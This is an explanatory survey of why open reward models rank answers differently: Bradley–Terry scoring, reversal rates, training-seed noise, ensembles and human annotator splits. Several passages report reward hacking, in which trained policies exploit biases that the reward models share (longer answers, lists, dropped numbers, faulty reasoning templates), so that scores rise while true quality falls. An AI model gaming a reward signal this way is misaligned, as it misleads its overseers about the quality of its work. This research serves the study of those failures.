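# Where reward models disagree: contested values, unclear requests and style

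## What reward models are and how their disagreement is measured

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, a prediction of how much people would prefer that answer. Developers mainly use reward models to train chatbots. Because people can compare only a limited number of answers, a developer trains a reward model on those comparisons, then uses it to score the far larger number of answers that a language model produces during training. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Developers also use reward models to pick the best of several drafts to show a user, and to filter data for later training.

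Many reward models are openly available. Benchmarks such as RewardBench, a public set of answer pairs covering chat, safety and reasoning, rank them by how often they give the better answer the higher score. Two models can earn nearly the same mark on such a test and still put the same pair of answers in opposite order. The finished chatbot's behaviour then depends on which reward model its developer picked. These reversals might be concentrated in moral and political questions, where people also disagree, in vague requests, or in answers that differ only in length, layout and tone. Telling these possibilities apart requires care over where the scores come from and how one counts disagreement.

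### Learning scores from comparisons

The raw material is the preference pair: one prompt, two candidate answers, and a label for the better one. The label may come from a crowd worker, an expert or another language model. Nobody supplies the score that an answer deserves. Training has to find scores that fit the comparisons, and most open reward models get them from a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

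P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here x is the prompt, r is the reward model's score, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The formula depends only on the margin, which is the difference between the two scores. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, describes reward-model training as logistic regression on score differences.

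Suppose a reward model gives answer A a score of 2 and answer B a score of 1. The margin is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the model in effect predicts that 73% of people would choose A. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the annotator's choice. If the annotator chose A, the loss is −ln 0.73, or 0.31. If the annotator chose B, it is −ln 0.27, or 1.31. The correction to the network's weights is proportional to the probability the model gave to the answer the annotator rejected, so it is almost three times as strong when the annotator chose B. The model's scores are the result of many thousands of these small corrections.

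The same arithmetic applies when people disagree. If seven of ten people choose A, the margin that fits their judgments best is ln(7/3), about 0.85. If they split five to five, the best margin is zero, and a trivial difference in training can decide which answer scores higher. We should therefore expect two models to rank some split pairs (pairs on which annotators disagree) in opposite orders, even if the models have learned much the same thing. A margin of zero can also mean that everyone finds the two answers equally good, and a single score for each answer can't distinguish that case from an even split.

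### Why raw scores cannot be compared

Subtracting one model's score from another's doesn't measure their disagreement, because the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the margin between the two scores a single model gives. Adding 100 to both scores in the example gives 102 and 101, but the margin is still 1, the predicted probability is still 73% and the loss is unchanged. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) state the general point in *Helping or Herding?*: for any reward model r(x, y), every model of the form r(x, y) + C(x) fits the comparisons equally well, where C(x) is a constant that may differ for each prompt. This was a problem for them because they wanted to combine several reward models by taking the median or minimum score, which is meaningless if each model has its own offset. They added a small penalty in training that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

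*Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) shows that the constant can change which answers are selected when the best 30% are taken from a pool that spans many prompts. This happens because the constant raises or lowers the scores of all answers to a prompt together. Choosing the best answer to a single prompt is unaffected, since every candidate's score moves by the same amount. The paper notes an exception for reward models trained by regression on ratings, such as a helpfulness grade from 0 to 4, instead of on comparisons. The regression loss penalises distance from the rating itself, so it pulls the constant towards a definite value.

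Reward models also score on different scales. In principle, a margin of 1 always means a 73% chance that the higher-scoring reply is preferred, but trained reward models differ widely in confidence, and some are trained with other objectives. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten open reward models score every token in their vocabularies (a token is a word or a fragment of one) as a reply to the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The models' average scores ranged from −30.4 to +16.6, and the variance ranged from under 0.001 to about 12. Two versions of Skywork's 27-billion-parameter model averaged −30.4 and −9.3, even though both were built from the same base model (the pretrained language model from which a reward model starts).

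The spread of raw scores can overstate how much reward models disagree. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) describes ten reward models trained on the same data over one frozen base model. For each preferred answer in four benchmark sets, the variance of the ten scores was between 3 and 14. Some of that variance may reflect disagreement about which answers are better, but ten models with identical margins between answers and different offsets could produce similar variances without reversing a single preference.

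### What one can measure instead

The simplest usable measure of disagreement is the reversal rate, the fraction of preference pairs that two reward models rank in opposite order. Differences in the offset or scale of the models' scores don't affect it. Two unrelated rankings would give a rate of 50%. In *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026), three reward models ranked ten answers that a language model wrote to each of 300 prompts, which makes 45 possible pairs per prompt. UltraRM-13B, an older open model, reversed 40.3% of pairs relative to a Skywork model built on Qwen and 31.0% relative to one built on Llama.

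These rates are probably high partly because all ten answers came from the same language model, so many were likely close in quality. The reversal rate counts a pair the same whether both models' margins are near zero or large. The measure also needs a rule for ties, which can be common when a language model does the grading. In Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's study, two commercial language models used as judges gave equal scores to 27% and 36% of within-prompt pairs, even after averaging over ten draws per answer.

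Kendall's tau summarises the same comparisons over a longer list of answers. It is the number of pairs that two rankings order the same way minus the number they order differently, divided by the total number of pairs. Without ties it equals 1 − 2d, where d is the reversal rate, so the two rates above correspond to taus of about 0.19 and 0.38. Tau is useful when one prompt has many answers. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) uses it on 100 answers to each of 50 prompts, and Christian and Kirk's group used it on the shared vocabulary of their ten models.

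Tau gives a swap between the 80th and 90th answers as much weight as a swap between the top two, though the lower swap makes no difference to a developer who keeps only the best answer. *Reward Shaping* therefore also reports how often two models choose the same best answer out of ten, which would happen on 10% of prompts by chance. UltraRM agreed with the Llama-based Skywork model on 35.7% of prompts and with the Qwen-based one on 19.7%. The reversal rates of the two pairs differed by nine points, while agreement on the best answer was only a little over half as high for the second pair.

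Neither measure registers how strongly two models differ. For that, Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, rescale each model's scores so that its lowest score in the whole dataset becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1. They then take the gap between the two models' normalised margins:

gap = | [s′₁(x, A) − s′₁(x, B)] − [s′₂(x, A) − s′₂(x, B)] |

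where s′₁ and s′₂ are the rescaled scores. Say one model's raw scores span 40 points and it puts A ahead of B by 8, a normalised margin of 0.20. Another model's scores span only 0.2, and it puts B ahead by 0.02, a normalised margin of −0.10. The gap is 0.30.

Two models can have a large gap between their margins and still prefer the same response. Margins of 0.7 and 0.1 both favour A but have a gap of 0.6, while margins of 0.05 and −0.05 favour different responses with a gap of only 0.1. Rescaling can also distort the margins, because it divides each one by the range of the model's scores. One extreme score widens that range and shrinks all the model's other margins. The per-prompt constant cancels within each margin, but it also widens the range if it spreads the scores of different prompts further apart.

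Luo and colleagues use the gap to find strong disagreements. From 1,000 prompts with five answers each, they select the ten pairs with the largest gap for each combination of two reward models, out of ten models in total. These pairs show what strong disagreements look like, but they can't show how common any kind of disagreement is because the selection excludes ordinary cases.

Benchmark accuracy, the figure most people look at, only loosely limits how often two reward models reverse each other. When they reverse each other on a labelled pair, exactly one of them is wrong, so the reversal rate is at least the difference between their error rates and at most the sum. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports results for open reward models, including two built on Llama 3.1, an earlier Skywork model and QRM. Both score 93.1% on RewardBench, so they can reverse each other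 on at most about 14% of it. On a harder test built from real human preferences, they score 62.2% and 60.6%, so the reversal rate could be anywhere from 1.6% to 77%.

### How different two reward models really are

A reversal rate is hard to interpret without knowing how much the two models have in common. The most similar models differ only in the random seed of the final training, which affects things like the order of the examples. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that retraining a model under the same logged settings reversed its ranking in 15% to 19% of pairs, so the baseline for comparing any two models is above zero.

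Reward models can also be built on base models from separate pretraining runs. Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained a language model called T5 from scratch five times at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and then fine-tuned each pretrained model five times per task. That gave 25 reward models for every task and size, five from each pretraining run. Few groups can afford to do this with a large model.

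More often, researchers keep the preference data the same and switch to a base model from another family. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) trained reward models from Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma with the same data and training settings. Any difference between two such reward models must come from their base models or from chance in training. The eight Skywork-Reward-V2 models allow a looser comparison of the same kind, since they were trained on one curated dataset from Llama and Qwen base models of several sizes.

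The last kind of comparison is between reward models that different developers trained on different data. It seems the natural test of whether reward models in general agree, but it is also the hardest to interpret because so much varies at once. *Reward Shaping* attributes the disagreement between UltraRM and the Skywork models to their different datasets and annotators. That is plausible, but the models also differ in base model and size, and the comparison cannot separate the effects of these differences.

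Reward models from different developers are not always independent either. *Skywork-Reward* (2024) observed that many open models on the RewardBench leaderboard, including several of the leading ones, had trained on the same public preference datasets. Liu and colleagues reported in 2025 that 16 of the top 20 models there used the same base model, directly or indirectly, or were fine-tuned on highly similar data. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's list of documented training sources includes four reward models from three developers that all used HelpSteer2, a public set of rated answers. The training sources of many other models are undocumented. Five of the ten models that Luo and colleagues compared came from Skywork. Agreement among open reward models is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that they have all captured the same human preferences, because they may agree only as a result of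 training on the same labels.

### Three candidate causes

A contested-value prompt is one whose best answer depends on a moral or political question that people disagree about. An underspecified request has several reasonable readings, so quite different answers can each be right. Style covers an answer's length, layout, tone and technical level, but not its content. *Diverging Preferences* (2024), a study of why human annotators disagree, defines the last two categories similarly. It attributes disagreement to underspecification when two answers address different valid readings of a task, and to style when personal taste matters more than content.

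The categories overlap. The request "Write something short about assisted dying for our parish newsletter" concerns a subject on which thoughtful people disagree. It is also vague, since the person asking might want a neutral explanation of a new law, a statement of the church's position or a reflection for grieving families. Suppose answer A is a plain 90-word paragraph arguing against assisted dying, and answer B is a 400-word survey of both sides with headings and bullet points. If one reward model scores A higher and another scores B higher, the reversal could come from a difference over assisted dying, over what the request meant, or over bullet points.

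*Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, describes how the causes of disagreement also overlap among human judges. Ambiguous wording can divide annotators along the lines of their social identity, and a text that is clear under one set of instructions can be ambiguous under another.

The three categories are hard to separate partly because contested values and underspecification are properties of a prompt, while style is a property of the two answers being compared, so one pair can easily fall under all three. Researchers can separate them cleanly by changing one thing at a time. They can give both answers the same length and layout but opposite positions, give them the same position in two layouts, or add a sentence to the request that settles what the writer wants. If the reversal disappears when only the layout changes, the original layout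 was necessary for it, though perhaps not sufficient. Pairs collected from real use are seldom matched this closely.

### Rate and share

The claim that reversals are concentrated on some kind of prompt can mean either that such prompts have a high reversal rate or that they account for a large share of all reversals. A kind of prompt can have a high reversal rate but account for few of the reversals, or the other way round. An invented set of 1,000 preference pairs, each filed under only one heading, illustrates this.

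| Kind of pair | Pairs | Reversal rate | Reversals | Share of all reversals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contested values | 50 | 40% | 20 | 11% |
| Underspecified request | 150 | 30% | 45 | 25% |
| Differing in style | 500 | 20% | 100 | 56% |
| Clear | 300 | 5% | 15 | 8% |
| All pairs | 1,000 | 18% | 180 | 100% |

A contested pair is twice as likely to produce a reversal as a pair that differs in style, but style pairs account for five times as many reversals because there are ten times as many of them. Even if the two models reversed each other on all 50 contested pairs, those pairs would account for only 50 of 210 reversals, or 24%. The reversal rate is more useful to someone deciding how far to trust a reward model on a political question, while a developer who wants to reduce total disagreement should look at each category's share of all reversals and, in this example, start with style.

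The share depends on the mixture of prompts, which the researcher usually chooses. If the numbers of contested and style pairs in the table were swapped and the rates stayed the same, contested prompts would supply 74% of reversals. A study that tests only political questions can therefore measure their reversal rate, but not their share of reversals in ordinary use.

Liu and colleagues used language models to label the preference pairs in their collection, rating 6.2% as highly controversial, 20.0% as moderately so and 73.8% as hardly at all. Human checkers accepted about nine in ten of these labels in a sample of 500. The invented figure of 5% contested pairs is therefore not far-fetched, although "controversial" here need not mean moral or political. The collection also poorly represents what people ask chatbots, since nearly a third of it is coding and over 99% of the samples contain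 text that language models wrote.

Each category's share also depends on how researchers file pairs that fit more than one category. Suppose 40 of the 50 contested pairs in the table also differ in style, and these 40 have the same 40% reversal rate. If a researcher files them under style, the contested share falls from 11% to 2% and the style share rises to 64%, even though the scores are unchanged.

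## Disagreement that comes from training alone

Two copies of a reward model trained on the same labels with different random seeds will disagree on some pairs of responses, so some reversals have nothing to do with the subject of the prompt. If two reward models reverse each other on 20% of political questions, that figure is hard to interpret until we know how often two such copies would do so on the same questions.

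### One set of labels, many seeds

Eisenstein and colleagues ran an unusually thorough version of this test in 2023. They used T5 models with 220 million to 3 billion parameters, which are small by present standards. They did five pretraining runs and five fine-tuning runs from each, which let them separate the effects of chance in pretraining from those in fine-tuning. Most studies lump the two together. For two of the three tasks, the models learned from human comparisons of Reddit post summaries or of a helpful assistant's replies. For the third, they learned to judge whether a summary of a news story was faithful to it.

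On held-out data from the same source, the 25 models for each task and size were almost equally accurate. The largest models averaged 71.4% on the summaries and 69.2% on the replies, with standard deviations of 0.8 and 0.6 points. But when the models scored several new answers written by a language model, they often gave their top scores to different ones. The table shows how often two of the largest models gave their top score to the same answer.

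| Answers per prompt | Summaries, different pretraining seeds | Summaries, same pretraining seed | Replies, different pretraining seeds | Replies, same pretraining seed | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78% | 86% | 81% | 86% | 50% |
| 4 | 62% | 74% | 67% | 75% | 25% |
| 16 | 40% | 57% | 44% | 55% | 6% |
| 64 | 26% | 43% | – | – | 2% |

When there are only two answers, models with different favourites rank them in opposite orders, which is a reversal. Across all three model sizes and both tasks, models with different pretraining seeds reversed the order of 19% to 22% of pairs, compared with 10% to 14% for models that shared a pretraining seed. With 16 answers, models with different pretraining seeds had different favourites more than half the time at every size. Larger models were no more consistent, and on the summaries the reversal rate between models that differed only in fine-tuning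 seed rose with size, from 10% to 14%.

Reward models trained on the same preference labels can disagree because their base models were pretrained with different random seeds. Many scoring rules fit the same comparisons about equally well, and the features a base model already represents make some of those rules easier to learn. Eisenstein and colleagues call this underspecification, meaning a gap in the training data, not a vague request from a user. Two models can therefore agree on answers that resemble the training data but disagree on other answers.

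More recent work mostly varies only the final training, but it supports the same conclusion. The retraining experiment by Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found a reversal rate of 15% to 19%, similar to the T5 results. *From Soft Targets to Reward Signals* (2026) reports accuracies between 74.3% and 74.9% for Bradley–Terry reward models trained with three seeds. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), a study of how to collect preference data cheaply, reports on five reward models trained with different seeds from a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. Their overall scores on RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench, had a standard deviation of 0.011. Five further runs with one fixed seed had a standard deviation of 0.004, so most of the variation comes from the seed and little from rounding differences in the hardware.

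A baseline of 10% to 20% is high next to the 31% and 40% that *Reward Shaping* found between models from different developers. The prompts and answers were different, so the baseline can't simply be subtracted from those figures. Even so, chance in training could plausibly cause a good part of the reversals that people attribute to different data or annotators. Base models from separate families, such as Llama and Gemma, add further differences, including some in values.

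### Why optimisation widens the gap

A reward model's score for an answer combines what similar models would also reward with the model's own error. When a developer keeps the highest-scoring of many answers, that error has probably raised the winner's score by a lot. Other reward models don't share the error, so they score the winner lower.

On the T5 summaries, the largest reward models gave an average summary a score of 0.67, and the summary each model scored highest out of 64 got an average of 2.88 from that model. Models with the same pretraining seed gave these top summaries an average of 2.63, and models with different pretraining seeds gave them 2.35. The gain over an average summary was therefore only about three quarters as large when measured by models with different pretraining seeds. The gap between a model's own score and the score from those models grew from 0.15 with two candidates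 to 0.27 with four and 0.53 with 64.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, derive a limit on this kind of overstatement. If v bounds the spread of a scorer's errors on one prompt and K is the number of candidates, then the expected overstatement of the winner, apart from any constant offset for the prompt, is at most:

√(2v ln K)

The limit rises slowly with the number of candidates, K, and never levels off. It is about 1.7 times as high with 64 candidates as with 4. It holds if very large errors are at least as rare as under a bell curve of comparable width.

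Reinforcement learning goes further than selection because it changes what the language model writes. Training rewards anything that raises the score, so the answers drift towards kinds of text that appear in none of the human comparisons, where the labels no longer keep the reward models in agreement. On the summarisation task, Eisenstein and colleagues drew five summaries per prompt every 2,000 training steps and measured how similarly pairs of reward models ranked them, using Spearman's rank correlation, a measure similar to Kendall's tau. Agreement fell as training went on, most of all when the penalty for departing from the original language model was weak. It was lower throughout for reward models with different pretraining seeds.

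Some of that fall may occur because reinforcement learning tends to make a language model's outputs more alike, and five similar summaries are harder to rank consistently than five varied ones. The experiment doesn't separate this effect from a real divergence in what the reward models favour. The consequence for a developer is much the same either way, because when a chatbot is tuned to one reward model, that model's scores for the chatbot's text are a poor guide to how another would score it.

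### Errors that every model shares

If each model makes its own chance errors, averaging several models' scores should cancel some of those errors. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested this with five small reward models that differed only in fine-tuning seed. One method subtracts a multiple of the variance from the average score, which penalizes answers the models disagree about. Another uses the lowest of the five scores. With either method, they could pick the highest-scoring of up to 12,500 answers without any decline in true quality, even after flipping a quarter of the training labels.

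That study measured "true quality" by the score of a larger reward model from a project called AlpacaFarm. The same model had supplied the training labels, so any bias in its scores was treated as correct. The test shows that an ensemble can remove the noise of individual training runs, but it could not have exposed a fault that every member learned from the labels.

Eisenstein and colleagues used human labels and reached a more mixed conclusion. Averaging helped, especially across pretraining seeds. When they picked the best of 64 summaries, it beat an ordinary summary 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with five fine-tuning seeds and 90.0% with five pretraining seeds. The difference was larger under reinforcement learning with a weak penalty. On the assistant task with the smallest reward models, the resulting chatbot's average score from a larger T5 judge was −0.35 with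 a single reward model, 0.04 with an average over fine-tuning seeds and 1.22 with an average over pretraining seeds.

But the ensembles did not prevent five faults that the researchers found by inspecting the outputs:

- On the assistant task, the share of replies laid out as lists rose from about 8% in the preference data to roughly half, both for the ensemble and for three of its five members.
- On the Reddit task, the ensemble doubled the length of the summaries.
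- It also doubled the length of the longest passage that a summary copied from the post.
- Training for factual accuracy made the news summaries shorter.
- It also made them drop numbers, which is a safe way to avoid getting a number wrong.

The preference data only partly explain these habits. Preferred summaries were slightly longer than rejected ones and copied slightly more, and training exaggerated both tendencies. But lists were about equally common in preferred and rejected replies. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong direction when answers are far from the training data. The models in an ensemble can disagree about which of two familiar answers is slightly better, yet still agree about an answer unlike any in their training data.

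Most of these faults are matters of style. If all reward models overrate long answers and lists, their shared bias produces no reversals. A low reversal rate on pairs that differ in layout may therefore mean either that the models score layout well or that they all have the same bias.

Afrin and Shihab put this into two equations. Suppose each of J models makes an error c + u, where c is common to all of them and u is its own, with the parts independent of one another. Then:

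variance of the average error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J

expected disagreement = Var(u) × (J − 1)/J

Disagreement here is the variance of the J scores around their average, after constant offsets are removed. With five models and Var(c) and Var(u) both equal to 1, the average has an error variance of 1.2 and the expected disagreement is 0.8. If the variance of the common error, Var(c), rises to 4, the error variance of the average rises to 4.2 but the disagreement stays at 0.8. Adding more models shrinks only the second term of the first equation. Analysis of the scores alone cannot recover c, because a common error and a real difference in quality would produce exactly the same scores. Finding c requires outside evidence, such as human judgments or problems with checkable answers.

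In a small audit, Afrin and Shihab estimated that four automated judges were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. The true figure could be higher, because they measured errors against another learned judge, and their analysis implies that its random mistakes would look exactly like errors shared by the four. On school mathematics problems, where they could check the answers, averaging the scores of five judges selected correct solutions slightly more often than using a single judge. None of the more elaborate ways of combining the scores clearly beat the plain average.

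Other recent work also finds that shared errors limit the benefit of combining reward models. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that with an ensemble of n unbiased reward models, the gap to ideal training shrinks at a rate of 1/√n, but cautions that models built from the same base tend to have correlated errors, which averaging can't remove. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), researchers trained a language model on the verdicts of several evaluator models instead of one. The rewards became smoother, but training collapsed just as it had with one evaluator. The panel's reward kept rising while accuracy on mathematics problems fell, because the language model had found faulty reasoning templates that most of the evaluators accepted.

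Disagreement can still be useful for the faults it does detect. In *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on rewards from an ensemble of twenty reward models. Under the loosest limit on drift, the trained model ended up worse than it began in 64% of cases. The variance penalty from Coste and colleagues reduced this only to 62%, whereas centring the scores and dividing them by their variance reduced it to 5%. The judge was again AlpacaFarm's reward model, and the ensemble had learned from AlpacaFarm's human labels, so this result too is weak evidence about faults that come from the labels. The members of all these ensembles differ only by chance, unlike those of ensembles that developers train to match the split in human votes.

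### Whether safety questions stand out

Training noise could be larger on some kinds of prompt than on others. The ten reward models in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* allow a rare comparison. The researchers first trained a Gemma model of 2 billion parameters, with a single scoring layer, or head, on top, on about 50,000 preference pairs. They then froze the base, attached nine more heads and trained all ten for half a pass through the data. Each head is a list of 2,048 weights that turns the base model's internal representation of a text into a score. The ten models therefore differ only in the last step of the calculation.

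Even so, the ten reward models gave widely varying scores to a plain, correct answer to "Who created Superman?", a question on which people's values don't differ. Banerjee and colleagues report the variance of the ten scores for each part of RewardBench, on a scale from 1 to 20, and the variance of the ten margins between the better and the worse answer.

| RewardBench set | Mean variance, margins | Mean variance, raw scores | Median variance, margins | Median variance, raw scores |
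|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 2.37 | 4.22 | 1.38 | 3.81 |
| Safety | 1.56 | 5.56 | 0.85 | 5.14 |
| Hard chat | 0.80 | 4.95 | 0.24 | 4.53 |
| Reasoning | 0.09 | 4.71 | 0.01 | 4.44 |

The heads' raw scores vary most on safety. Taking the margin, the difference between the scores for two answers, cancels each head's offset. Margins vary most on ordinary chat, followed by safety. The correction is largest for reasoning. If the heads' scores for the two answers varied independently and equally, the variance of the margin would be twice that of a single score, or about 9.4. It is 0.09, so nearly all the apparent disagreement about reasoning came from the heads' offsets.

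*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* treats the remaining spread in margins as proof that the heads learned different preferences. The spread does rule out a difference in offsets alone, but the heads may also differ in scale. Suppose the heads differ only in the scale of their margins, with multipliers that have a standard deviation of 0.2. A pair with an average margin of 6 would then show a variance of 1.44, and a pair with an average margin of 1 would show 0.04, even though every head ranks both pairs the same way. *From Soft Targets to Reward Signals* reports such a difference in scale, with the average size of a margin varying by 8% across three seeds.

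This matters for the comparison because the chat set draws on sources such as AlpacaEval Easy and MT-Bench Easy, where the better answer is often obvious and margins are probably wide. Its high variance may therefore reflect models that confidently agree on which answer is better. Hard chat has closer calls, so a smaller variance there could go with more reversals. Banerjee and colleagues give no reversal rates for the four sets, and their ranking by variance doesn't show which sets have more reversals.

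The training method is another reason for caution, because much of the spread between the heads may be left over from their random starting weights. A standard optimiser moves each weight by roughly the learning rate per step. The heads trained for 2,060 steps at a rate that started at 0.00001 and then decayed, so a weight could shift by only about 0.01. Random starting weights in a layer of this size are usually about that large. *ActiveUltraFeedback* relies on these leftover differences in the ensemble that selects its data, and penalises each head for moving away from its starting weights because the heads would otherwise converge on one solution.

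Their five separately trained Llama reward models offer a second comparison by kind of prompt, which avoids the problem of scale by using benchmark results. Across seeds, the standard deviation of the benchmark scores was 0.019 for factual accuracy, about 0.03 for mathematics, following precise instructions and staying on topic, and 0.036 for safety. A standard deviation from five runs is uncertain by about a third, so the small difference between safety and the categories near 0.03 means little. The least stable category was "ties" (0.072), which tests prompts with several equally correct answers. Because these figures come from benchmark scores, they may also miss reversals.

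The spread on safety could be wider than the estimated standard deviation of 0.036. The average improvement over the base model on safety was 0.453 across the five seeds, but 0.546 across the five runs that all used seed 42, which barely varied. Seed 42 therefore beat the average by more than twice the estimated standard deviation. Neither set of prompts tests moral disagreement directly, since RewardBench's safety questions mostly concern when a chatbot should refuse a request. But a difference of that size between two developers' models could easily be mistaken for a difference in refusal policy, and ruling out the seed as the cause would take several training runs of each model.

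## What human annotators disagree about, and whether reward models register it

Chance in training should most easily change which of two answers a reward model scores higher when the answers are close in quality. Pairs that people disagree about are the obvious place to look for such answers. *Diverging Preferences* reports how common these pairs are, what people disagree about and how reward models score them.

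### How often annotators split

The study covers two datasets in which several people judged every pair. MultiPref has 10,461 pairs built on 5,323 prompts, with four annotators per pair. Two of the four have a graduate degree in a relevant field and two are crowd workers, according to *ResponseRank* (2025), a paper on learning preference strength. Each annotator picks the better answer or declares a tie, and marks any preference as clear or slight. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, with three to five annotators per pair. They grade each answer's helpfulness from 1 to 5 instead of choosing between the two. The researchers treat a difference of one grade as a slight preference and anything larger as a significant one.

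*Diverging Preferences* counts a pair of answers as split if annotators prefer different answers, unless every judgment is a tie or a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs are split. In 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, some annotators significantly prefer one answer while others significantly prefer the other. HelpSteer2's original release left out pairs with high disagreement, which *Diverging Preferences* adds back, so reward models trained on that release learned mostly from pairs on which annotators agreed.

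The chance of a dissenting vote rises with the number of voters, so the gap between 39% and 24% doesn't show that MultiPref's questions are more contentious. If 80% of people would choose A, three annotators will disagree 48% of the time, four 59% of the time, and 25 almost always. Grading the answers separately may also hide small preferences, since two answers of slightly different quality can get the same grade.

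### What they split over

To find out why people disagreed, the researchers read 100 split pairs from each dataset and listed ten causes. Three of the researchers then labelled 50 new pairs from each dataset, choosing as many causes per pair as they thought applied. They agreed moderately, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.59 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The table gives the share of split pairs in which each cause appears.

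| Cause | Example of what divides people | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecified task | Asked to pretend to be a database server, one answer describes the server and the other acts as one | 20% | 22% |
| Verbosity | 356 words or 53 on whether to give a gold or a silver necklace | 38% | 44% |
| Format | A numbered list or headings for a comparison of two styles of hot pot | 20% | 32% |
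| Aesthetic taste | Two recipes for refried beans in the manner of "Jabberwocky" | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | How much physics to put into an explanation of Schrödinger's cat | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | Whether to list ways of physically disciplining a pet | 16% | 0% |
| Capabilities | Whether to give up on a garbled sum or guess what it means | 4% | 4% |
| Complying or refusing | Whether to help design a video game about overthrowing the US government | 5% | 4% |
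| Two kinds of refusal | Two ways of correcting a question that assumes Latinos are privileged | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | A false statement or broken output that some annotators miss or forgive | 14% | 24% |

The percentages add up to about 160% in each dataset, so the average split pair has about 1.6 causes. Verbosity, format, taste and complexity together make up about half of the labels in MultiPref and two thirds in HelpSteer2. Underspecification accounts for about one label in eight.

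The individual figures are rough because the samples are small. If a cause appears in 20 of 100 pairs, its true share could be from 13% to 29%. The difference between 20% and 22% for underspecification could therefore be due to chance, but the difference between 20% and 0% for pairs of refusals is too large to be.

These figures are also shares, not rates, because the researchers labelled only pairs on which annotators split. We therefore can't tell from the 38% figure for verbosity whether a difference in length makes people more likely to disagree. That would require the same labels on pairs where annotators agreed.

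None of the ten causes is a difference in moral or political values. Disagreements over values are probably counted among the refusals. One answer to the question about Latinos explains that every group has the capacity for both privilege and oppression, while the other apologises and rejects the premise. People could disagree about these answers because they have different views on ethnicity or on how a chatbot should correct a user, and the refusal category covers both. But if pairs with full answers on opposite sides of a moral question were common in these datasets, the researchers would probably have needed a category for them. They built the list from 200 split pairs, so such pairs are unlikely to be more than a few per cent of the total.

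How much of the disagreement involves refusals depends heavily on the prompts. The four causes that involve safety, capabilities or refusing add up to 45% in MultiPref and 8% in HelpSteer2. MultiPref takes some of its prompts from a dataset that Anthropic collected to provoke harmful answers, and these give a chatbot far more reason to refuse than ordinary requests do. The choice of prompts can also hide other causes. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), which describes a later dataset in the series, notes that HelpSteer2-Preference left out code and prompts in languages other than English. For the coding prompts in the later dataset, annotators had to judge whether the code had enough comments and followed established conventions. Programmers are known to disagree about both, so a dataset with a lot of code would probably add causes missing from the table.

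### Momentary noise or lasting difference

A split vote can arise because half the public firmly prefers A and the other half firmly prefers B. It can also arise because everyone finds the choice so close that they might answer differently tomorrow. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) shows how to distinguish these situations by asking the same people twice. Count a vote for A as +1 and a vote for B as −1. Let μ be the average vote and τ the variance between different people's own long-run averages. Then:

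chance that two different people disagree = (1 − μ²)/2

chance that one person's two votes disagree = (1 − μ² − τ)/2

Subtracting the chance that one person contradicts themselves from the chance that two people disagree leaves τ/2, which depends only on lasting differences between people. With two fixed camps of equal size, μ is 0 and τ is 1, so two people disagree half the time and nobody contradicts themselves. If everyone effectively answers by coin toss, both chances are 50% and the difference is zero.

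MultiPref and HelpSteer2 collected each pair's votes from different people, so this test can't be applied to them. *Diverging Preferences* concludes that most splits reflect individual taste rather than mistakes, because the researchers could find a sensible reason for most of them and saw errors in only 14% or 24%. This suggests taste is the cause, but the reasons they found may not be why these annotators differed. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) adds that repeated human judgments of the same item often form clusters or opposite poles instead of varying slightly around an average. Annotators who fall into real camps would produce that pattern, but with only three to five grades per answer, as in HelpSteer2, an apparent cluster can easily arise by chance.

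### Margins on split pairs

*Diverging Preferences* tests whether reward models give split pairs the small margins that would fit them best, using 500 held-out pairs from each dataset. The researchers trained reward models from an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, some on one combined label per pair and some on every annotator's label. They also tested an LLM judge, a language model prompted to compare the two answers and either pick a winner or declare a tie.

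The table shows average results for different kinds of pair. In an agreed preference, no annotator rejected the answer the majority chose. In an agreed tie, most annotators called the answers equal. The margin comes from a reward model trained by regression on combined grades, so it is in units of HelpSteer2's five-point scale.

| Kind of pair | Margin, HelpSteer2 | Judge named a winner, HelpSteer2 | Judge named a winner, MultiPref |
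|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed preference | 1.57 | 64.6% | 73.1% |
| Agreed tie | 0.86 | 51.9% | 42.6% |
| Split | 1.22 | 57.3% | 73.8% |
| Split, with significant preferences on both sides | 1.34 | 65.0% | 76.0% |

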